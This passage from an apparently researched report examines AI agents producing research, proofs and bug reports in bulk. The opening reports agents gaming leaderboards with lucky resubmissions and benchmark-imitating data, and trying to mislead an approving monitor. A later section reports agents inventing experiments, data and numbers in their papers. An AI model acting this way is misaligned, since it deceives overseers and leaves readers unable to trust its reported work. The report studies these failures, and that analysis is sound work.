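A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approved proposals. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the researchers excluded it. The monitor used the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that the agents also failed to recognise as cheating.

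In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the best result closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is weaker evidence than the main results because the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was not an independent test here.

### What a score changes

Both studies used Opus 4.8, so a difference in models can't explain why one failed and the other succeeded. Chen's agents found out quickly whether an idea had worked, and they lost little by trying a bad one. Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves whether an idea was bad or they had tested it badly, and they repeatedly gave up too soon. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that Anthropic's agents outperformed human researchers on another problem with a measurable target.

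The score is probably only part of the explanation. Chen's study had more agents, a different harness and an easier standard, since a method only had to beat an untrained model and a set of untested ideas. Nobody assessed whether the agents' short papers were good enough for NeurIPS. People also did much of the open-ended work before the runs began, when they chose the ten problems and made sure the benchmarks measured them.

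That preparation is impossible for a problem nobody has recognised yet. Chen and colleagues note that rare or new failures have no benchmark, and that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. An earlier version on Anthropic's blog was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the result better. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that when there is no such benchmark, agents could produce safety research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

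OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents hypothetically succeeded at 80% of all tasks of that length, they would have succeeded at fewer than 40% without human intervention.

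OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge these sessions and left out those with an uncertain outcome. That probably removed many of the open-ended tasks, on which agents may need more help. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, but OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering. People also still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### Papers that misreport the work

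A reader who can't repeat the experiments in a paper has to trust its account of them. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents report their experiments honestly. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. One task was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method could tolerate. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions, and had no time limit.

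None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons were claims of work the agent had not done, descriptions that didn't match the code, and numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | Papers that passed the integrity check, out of 15 | Average share of integrity criteria met | Median length of run |
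|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 1.3 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 2.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 7.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 4.8 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 19.5 hours |

To pass, a paper had to meet every one of its criteria, about 18 on average, so Opus 5.5 could meet 90% of the criteria and still have most of its papers fail. The newest models are clearly more honest about their work, but Astra's papers also fell short of what the scientists had asked for.

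GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which might explain its high score. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude ranked the companies' models in the same order, which is some evidence against favouritism, but it passed twice as many papers. If it also passed twice as many of the full 135, more than two thirds would still fail.

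Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their Opus 4.8 agents hid or distorted results to support a more attractive conclusion. They did find five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five. Lee's criteria also cover careless mistakes, such as a number that doesn't match the logs, so the same model could pass Kirgis's test and fail Lee's.

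Many of the wrong numbers seem to be careless mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. One paper gave an encoder's result as 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the closest match was a configuration setting.

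A program that only searched the files for each number in the paper would accept 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote one that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the results. It approved 85 claims, and people agreed with 78 of them. But it approved only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also correct. It can reduce the amount a person has to check, but it can't identify the false claims by itself.

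Other mistakes don't involve numbers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) found papers describing extra experiments that were never run, although the writing agent had explicit instructions not to invent any. The invented experiments tended to appear in secondary analyses, where reviewers look less closely. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that two research systems sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the supplied data without saying so.

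*ScientistOne* (2026) counted invented references in papers from five systems. Two systems had none, including the study's own, also called ScientistOne, while the worst had 42 out of 201. But one of ScientistOne's papers described a search guided by a language model when the code was a fixed routing rule that never called one.

Readers can catch more of these problems if they have the agent's files. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment in which auditors tried to identify flawed papers in a balanced set. They were right 53.7% of the time with only the paper, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time when they also had the code, logs and other records of the work.

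## Mathematical proofs produced in bulk

A formal proof spells out all of its reasoning so that a program can check it. Its author, whether a person or a model, writes both the statement and the proof in a language such as Lean, which rejects any proof with gaps. An ordinary mathematical paper leaves out steps that an expert can fill in, so a reader has to judge whether they really can be filled in.

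A textbook might prove that the square of an even number is even in one line: if n = 2k, then n² = 2(2k²). A Lean proof must also justify each rewriting with a rule of logic, a definition, or a theorem already proved in Lean. Many of those theorems come from Mathlib, a large shared library. Other programs can find the routine steps, but nobody has to trust those programs, because Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks each step of the finished proof.

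Lean is an unusually good verifier for bulk runs because its kernel should reject every bad argument, even if a model tries thousands. A proof also holds for every case its statement covers, not just for tested inputs.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't check whether that statement is the one people intended.

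Suppose somebody wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. This is the twin prime conjecture, a famously hard problem. They write it in Lean like this:

```
theorem close_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ,
  N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ q ∧ p - q ≤ 2
```

In words, for every whole number N there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with p − q at most 2. This is easy to mistake for the twin prime conjecture, because two different large primes can't be closer than 2. But the symbol ℕ makes p and q natural numbers, so Lean evaluates 11 − 29 as 0 instead of a negative number. The primes 11 and 29 therefore meet the condition, as does any pair with the smaller prime first. To prove the theorem, a model only has to pick two primes above N and call the smaller one p, which is always possible because, as Euclid showed, there are infinitely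 many primes. The kernel would be right to accept the proof, even though the proof establishes nothing about twin primes. Changing the last condition to q = p + 2 would fix the statement.

Problems with such slips tend to be overrepresented among the proofs from a bulk run. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model gets 1,000 hard problems in Lean and that 5% of the statements contain a slip that makes them easy. If it proves 80% of the faulty statements and 2% of the sound ones, it produces 40 and 19 proofs respectively. All 59 proofs are valid, but 68% of them don't prove the intended statement. As with tests that pass wrong programs, this share rises when the correctly stated problems are harder.

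### What people still have to trust

Anyone who relies on a formal proof without reading it trusts four things:

- **The statement.** Somebody has to compare it with the original question.
- **The definitions.** A file could redefine "prime" to mean "odd", and the theorem would look the same but say something else.
- **The axioms.** These are assumptions that need no proof. Lean has three standard ones, but a file can add more, including the conjecture itself. It can also contain the placeholder `sorry`, which fills a gap by assuming whatever is missing.
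- **The checker.** The kernel could have a bug, or a file could bypass it, for example by using an option that switches the kernel's check off.

A second program can guard against most of the deliberate tricks. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes using one called Comparator, which comes from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator requires the submitted theorem, and every definition it depends on, to match a trusted copy of the statement exactly. It allows only the three standard axioms, and it runs the proof through a fresh kernel in a sandbox, so nothing the agent did to its own copy of Lean can affect the result. Users then have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox, and a person still has to read the statement.

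An earlier run shows how much that reading matters. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on 353 formal statements of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent resolved nine statements, which came from seven problems, but it unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. One of the other three concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, which can mean several things. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and the statement remains open under a third.

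### Two hundred graded answers

Google DeepMind has published the clearest figures on what a bulk run produces without formal proof. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that a website of Erdős's problems listed as open in early December 2025. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose, and a model reviewed them. It returned 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians then graded them. Twelve were too ambiguous to classify, often because the question was open-ended. The other 200 came out as follows:

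| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but beside the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

These rates apply only to answers that had already passed model review. A wrong answer passed that review on at least 22% of the problems for which Aletheia produced no correct answer.

A perfect proof checker could have removed the 137 flawed answers but none of the 50 in the middle row, which were correct but did not address the intended problem. Those 50 made up 79% of the 63 correct answers. Aletheia had not received the website's conventions, so it often read a technical term in a valid sense that Erdős had not intended. In other cases the website had left something out. Erdős himself misstated problem 75 in one of his papers, where a stronger version also left out a condition on the size of the graph, and the site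 copied the problem accurately. Aletheia correctly answered the problem as listed, and the team learned only from outside experts that it was not the one Erdős had intended.

Even the 13 answers were mostly not new. Five pointed to solutions that were already published, and in four Aletheia had apparently rediscovered published solutions by itself. Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The remaining four results were new, but two of them solved only part of a problem, and Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four deserved a research paper by itself. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the early AI solutions to Erdős problems as generally low-hanging fruit.

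The search for earlier solutions took the most work. The team once believed it had nine new results, but it cut the count to four after finding earlier solutions in the literature. None of the reductions came from a mathematical error. A formal proof would not have helped with this search either. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without credit.

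The paper credits 18 people with mathematical contributions, but there appears to be no published total of their hours. At an illustrative two hours each, the 212 candidates would have taken 424 hours, or 106 for each new result. The real figure depends on how the team divided the work. Mathematicians without specialist knowledge first cut the list to 27, and a smaller group of experts studied those closely. Expert judgement was inconsistent, as it was for research papers. Five mathematicians graded one solution that claimed a step followed from "standard" theorems. Four accepted it and one did not, and they still disagreed after discussing it. Writing the proof in Lean would have settled that dispute, because the model would have had to write out the step.

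### Sixty-eight conjectures and a $300 limit

Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, had criticised using it to measure AI progress because the problems vary so much in difficulty. He and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI therefore built a harder benchmark from it. Bloom picked problems whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. All were open in August 2026.

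The resulting 68 conjectures are all stated in Lean. An agent had to prove or disprove each one without human help or internet access, although it had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. The agent got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours, and Comparator checked the result. Fifty of the Lean statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Where that library had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the most faithful one. A largely automatic process wrote the other 18, and he checked each against the original.

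A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. It disproved one for $218 in 15 hours and proved the other for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Astra's other 66 attempts produced no accepted proof within the limit. These failures were unusually harmless because no expert had to read the attempts to know they had failed, whereas experts had to read the agents' research papers to find failures.

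Adamczewski and Bloom also ran Astra many more times, with larger budgets and different settings. It resolved five conjectures in total:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

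Problem 1, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 for n = 4. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^n as one likes, provided n is large enough. Astra first solved the problem during the main run, but the solution cost more than $300, so it didn't count towards the score.

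Together, the runs cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture. The main run cost about $10,000 per success. The retries added to the cost but produced little, since all 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures failed. Some failures may have come from working in Lean, because an agent with a correct argument can run out of budget while proving standard results that Mathlib lacks.

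### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection, most of it without such checks. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems as part of an evaluation. Most of the published results followed one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions included results on the Riemann zeta function, which is important in the study of prime numbers, and on the Hodge conjecture in geometry.

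The manuscripts form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes consequences or alternative proofs. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published answers to about 9% of the problems it tried. This isn't a success rate, because OpenAI chose which results to include, and some of the answers may be wrong.

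Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much people helped with the proofs. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not release the prompts, which can contain a lot of mathematical guidance. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who would treat such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

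Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts had a Lean proof. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers, and warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could be wrong. It had been more cautious with an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in August, when it said it had helped formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

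### What has happened to them since

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised another 14. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims and clearer assumptions among the changes.

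Accounts differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI says an internal audit found it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. If OpenAI is right, its own checks could have found the error before publication.

By then, OpenAI had changed or withdrawn seventeen manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release, but that share is a poor guide to how many of the others are wrong. An error in one manuscript also affects those that build on it. If each argument independently has a 95% chance of being sound, a manuscript that relies on its own argument and two earlier ones has an 86% chance.

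Mathematicians have looked at parts of the release. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory, thought seven were relevant, and found only one with a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the writing as AI rubbish. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, found that the papers he read did better at citing other people's work.

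The strongest positive evidence comes from the Erdős benchmark, because Bloom had chosen its problems before the release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them by OpenAI's release. Astra had solved only two in September. These results don't show how reliable the rest of the release is, since the manuscripts without Lean proofs are the most likely to contain errors.

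Nobody appears to have independently counted how many of the 722 manuscripts have held up, and doing so would take a great deal of work. In First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, 30 expert referees reviewed 39 submissions. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would need about 555 referees. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have left mathematicians more time to judge which results mattered. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would give a fairer idea of what the model can do.

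### A Lean proof that doesn't match its paper

OpenAI had announced its best-known result a month earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed that such a flow can break down, and the company published both a paper and a Lean proof. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and checking it took another 17.

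A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then compared the two documents and found that the Lean proof does not match the paper's argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

If Hansen is right, the theorem is probably correct, but the paper's argument is no longer guaranteed to be. Mathematicians who want to learn a new method from the paper would have to check its argument themselves. The same could be true of some of the 722 manuscripts, because a Lean proof of a main result doesn't show that the text beside it is correct. A useful check would compare the final statements in the paper and the code, and also match the paper's steps with the code's lemmas.

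How independently the model worked is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

### Proofs too long to read

On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Such a proof would solve half of another of the seven prize problems. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI had not released it. The Lean version has around a million lines.

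OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the result, which took them two weeks. They checked that the Lean code proved the right statement, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. It is sensible to have experts read the part that needs their judgement and have the kernel check the million lines. The statement can still be hard to check, because it depends on the definitions of everything it mentions. OpenAI chose the committee, but the committee has published the Lean code, so other people can repeat the check.

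Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. This proof is still longer, at 17 million lines of Lean. At 300 lines an hour, a person would need about 28 years of full-time work to read it. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed with several proof checkers that every step is valid. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* contrasts this with a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. He had shared it months earlier, and mathematicians were still working through it.

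Even if the checkers had no bugs, the statement they checked has to be the real Riemann hypothesis, so Understanding AI goes too far in saying that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had bugs. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted on 25 November that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the statement was correct. Checking this should be manageable, because the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state once the zeta function is defined correctly. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was already 98% or 99% sure that the proof was right.

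Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a version of the problem he understood, so this was not an unattended run. Claude then supplied key steps, which he admits he doesn't yet fully understand.

On the same day, he and Buckmaster claimed a stronger result on Navier–Stokes, in which a calm fluid reaches infinite speed without any outside force. Their proof also depends on a numerical certificate, which they had not yet released. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported on 22 November that nobody outside the team had checked the claim.

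## Software bug reports produced in bulk

A bug report can be almost as easy to check as a formal proof. If it includes a file that crashes a program, a maintainer can open the file in that program and see whether it crashes. Deciding how much the crash matters and fixing the bug take much longer.

Searching for bugs suits bulk runs better than building a compiler or a browser does. A program consists of separate files, so a harness can start one run for each. The runs don't have to share a design or merge their work, and a run that finds nothing wastes only its own tokens. In early 2026, Anthropic (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 scan nearly 6,000 files of the Firefox browser. Anthropic sent 112 reports, roughly one for every 50 files, to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. People at Mozilla then had to sort them, because even a wrong report takes time to check.

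### From a suspicion to a fix

Each report starts as a model's suspicion that some piece of code is wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes early experiments in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code. So many of their suspicions were false that Mozilla could not use the method on a large scale. In its newer system, built on its existing fuzzing tools, an agent writes and runs a test case, so the system can dismiss suspected bugs that the agent can't reproduce.

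Mozilla next checks the findings against its known issues, in case someone has already reported the same bug. Duplicates are easy to miss. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals in its public count of reports fell in November, mainly because many reports duplicated Anthropic's other findings. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity also found several cases in which a fix seems to have come out before Anthropic reported the bug. He works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, the bugs that attackers could exploit.

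Someone then rates how serious the bug is. Mozilla rates a bug "high" if normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it, "moderate" if the victim would have to do something unusual and complicated, and "low" if it is a nuisance but far from harming users. Finally, engineers write a fix, review it, test it and release it. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort.

### What a reproducible failure proves

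A crash that anyone can reproduce is strong evidence of a bug because it doesn't depend on the model's explanation, which can be persuasive even when the bug doesn't exist.

The crash is much weaker evidence of how severe the bug is. Mozilla rates bugs by the kind of memory error they cause and generally doesn't build an attack to test whether they can be exploited. This saves time and makes Mozilla less likely to dismiss a dangerous bug. But Firefox has several layers of protection, and Mozilla says a single high-rated bug is usually not enough to compromise the browser. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn the bugs it had reported into working attacks. It succeeded in two cases, and only in a test environment without some of Firefox's protections. A skilled attacker might do better, so the experiment doesn't show that the other bugs were harmless.

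A test case can also depend on conditions that never occur in practice. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program and code library that transfers data over the internet. He writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into. Some of the reports he gets combine curl's options in ways no real application is likely to.

Some vulnerabilities don't cause a crash. For example, a program might accept a request that it should refuse. A test case can show that the program accepts the request, but someone who knows what the program is meant to do has to judge whether that is wrong.

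A run that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code has no bugs. After Opus 4.6 had scanned Firefox, Mozilla found another 271 security bugs with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and a different harness. Mozilla doesn't think it has found them all.

### The Firefox results

Mozilla classified 22 of the 112 reports from Opus 4.6 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those as high severity. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) gives the same counts. According to InfoQ (2026), the other 90 were also bugs, and Mozilla had fixed most of them by March. If so, nearly every report described a real bug, but only about a fifth described a security problem.

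One Anthropic researcher reproduced the first bug on a separate machine, and two others confirmed it. By the time Anthropic reported it, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each item, even if Anthropic wasn't sure that a crash affected security. Mozilla's engineers told InfoQ that most AI-generated bug reports were garbage but that these were different because each came with a small test case, a detailed demonstration and a proposed fix. The engineers could therefore check them quickly.

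In Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. They made up most of the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in April. Outsiders reported 41 of the rest, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about two thirds of those with AI. In 2025, Mozilla usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month.

These figures are good evidence that bulk runs can find real bugs, since Mozilla doesn't sell the model and had to fix the bugs itself. But they count only the bugs Mozilla fixed. Mozilla hasn't said how long its engineers spent sorting the candidates or how many they rejected, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these figures.

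### Nearly 38,000 candidates

Anthropic has published more complete figures for its own scans of open-source software with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. It used six outside security firms to reproduce findings, judge whether they were real and rate them. The table compares the May counts in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) with those on Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, updated in November.

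| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers responded to | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Reported bugs that maintainers fixed | 97 | 629 |

The 94.2% comes from a selected sample. The programme gives priority to the findings that look most serious, so the rate may not apply to the 31,590 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed. "Valid" also includes duplicates and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code seldom runs. Anthropic calls the number of fixes a more reliable measure of impact, although it lags behind.

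Most of the reports reached maintainers without an independent check. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unsorted findings, and it warns that these may include false positives. The other 1,862 reports came from the firms' reviews and make up less than a third of the findings the firms judged valid. Some of the remaining valid findings were duplicates, and others are waiting because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

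Mythos Preview tends to rate bugs as more serious than people do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical and that people, mostly at the outside firms, then assessed. The reviewers judged 1,587 of these findings (90.6%) valid but rated only 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical, so the model had overrated about 31% of the valid bugs. The sample includes only bugs that the model rated high or critical, so it can't show how often the model underrates a dangerous one.

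Anthropic earlier reported a more favorable figure. Its contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time in a sample of 198, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. The article objects that this figure doesn't measure how often the model flagged code with no vulnerability. It adds that independent researchers found that similar models also invented plausible vulnerabilities in already repaired code.

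Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and used Mythos Preview on its own code, also says that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not they exist, and that the hedged findings far outnumber the solid ones. It thought Mythos Preview was clearly better in this respect. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with the model and considered its false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

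### What changed at curl

Stenberg has received both kinds of AI report in large numbers. Fewer than 5% of the vulnerability reports that curl received in 2025 were valid, compared with about 15% in earlier years, according to *Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Patrowl. Many of the invalid reports were AI-generated, and Stenberg ended curl's vulnerability reward programme in January 2026 because of them.

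The reports then improved. By April, curl was again confirming 15% or 16% of them, according to the summary of Stenberg's account in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In his newsletter that month, Stenberg (2026) wrote that reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. More than twenty other open-source projects told him they had seen the same trend. By autumn, he said the worthless reports were practically gone, even though every report curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent.

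Whether a report was made with AI therefore doesn't determine whether it is good. Test cases explain part of the difference. Stenberg says that AI reports now often include a good test case, and that producing one used to be a complicated part of a researcher's work. The people who handle a model's findings before they reach the maintainer also matter. Engineers at a company called AISLE use AI to examine curl's code, and the company has found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities in about a year. Stenberg credits AISLE's skilled people as well as its accurate findings, and its employees have also contributed several dozen changes to curl. He prefers reports that open with a short summary written by a person, because he finds that models always write too much.

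Ending the rewards may have helped by removing the incentive to submit guesses. But models and harnesses improved over the same months, so curl's figures can't show how much each change contributed.

Anthropic's first scan of curl with Mythos Preview, in May, found one real vulnerability, which Stenberg rated low severity. Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* quotes his conclusion that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new OSS Scanner found a flaw that curl rated high severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, notes that curl had published only two others with that rating since 2021. His team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

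Curl then joined the scanner's regular service, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Each came with a test case. The model had rated one of them medium and the other 44 low. Curl's maintainers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated low | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

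Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, close to the 94.2% that outside firms judged valid in Anthropic's wider programme. But curl's maintainers considered only five of them vulnerabilities. A programme can have a high share of valid findings even if maintainers think few of them affect security.

Curl is an unusually hard target because many people and tools have already searched it for flaws. Its maintainers had also recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability. A less carefully tested project would probably have had more serious flaws in its batch of reports.

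### When a batch helps a maintainer

The benefit of a batch depends on how many reports are valid and how long each takes to check:

sorting time per valid report = time per check / share of valid reports

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a maintainer receives 100 bug reports without test cases. Each takes an hour to check, and 5% describe real bugs. Checking them all takes 100 hours, or 20 hours per real bug. A second batch of 100 includes test cases, which cut each check to 15 minutes, and 90% of its reports describe real bugs. Checking this batch takes 25 hours, or about 17 minutes per real bug.

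If a maintainer could find a similar bug alone in four hours, a batch of reports saves time only when checking takes less than four hours per valid report. If each report takes an hour to check, more than 25% must be valid. If good test cases cut that to 15 minutes, a little over 6% is enough, so the batch can contain many more false alarms and still save time.

However, the better batch creates more work overall. If each fix takes three hours, the first batch needs 15 hours of repairs and the second needs 270. Sorting brings the totals to 115 and 295 hours. A volunteer with ten hours a week would need almost seven months to finish the second batch.

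Accurate severity ratings would shorten the maintainer's work. If only ten of the 90 real bugs matter to users, the maintainer could sort the batch and fix those ten in 55 hours. If the model labels every bug a vulnerability, the maintainer also has to work out which ten matter.

### AI-written fixes

There appears to be no published count of how many AI-written security fixes are correct. Anthropic recommends checking automatically that the original test case no longer triggers the bug and that the program's existing tests still pass. It says it can't guarantee that a patch passing both checks is good enough to merge, and it advises maintainers to review such patches as carefully as any other patch from an outside contributor. In METR's study, maintainers rejected many patches that had passed similar tests.

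A fix can also handle the reported case but miss a related one. Stenberg writes that whenever curl announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, many researchers use AI to look for omissions in the fixes and for similar mistakes elsewhere.

Several of the November findings came with proposed patches. Some were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. Anyone who applied the batch's advice without reading it would have added a vulnerability to curl, because the finding that was completely wrong recommended replacing correct behaviour with a method that would have caused the problem it warned about.

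Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was used to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security, its product for companies to scan their own code. It does not say how many of those patches later needed correction.

### A growing queue

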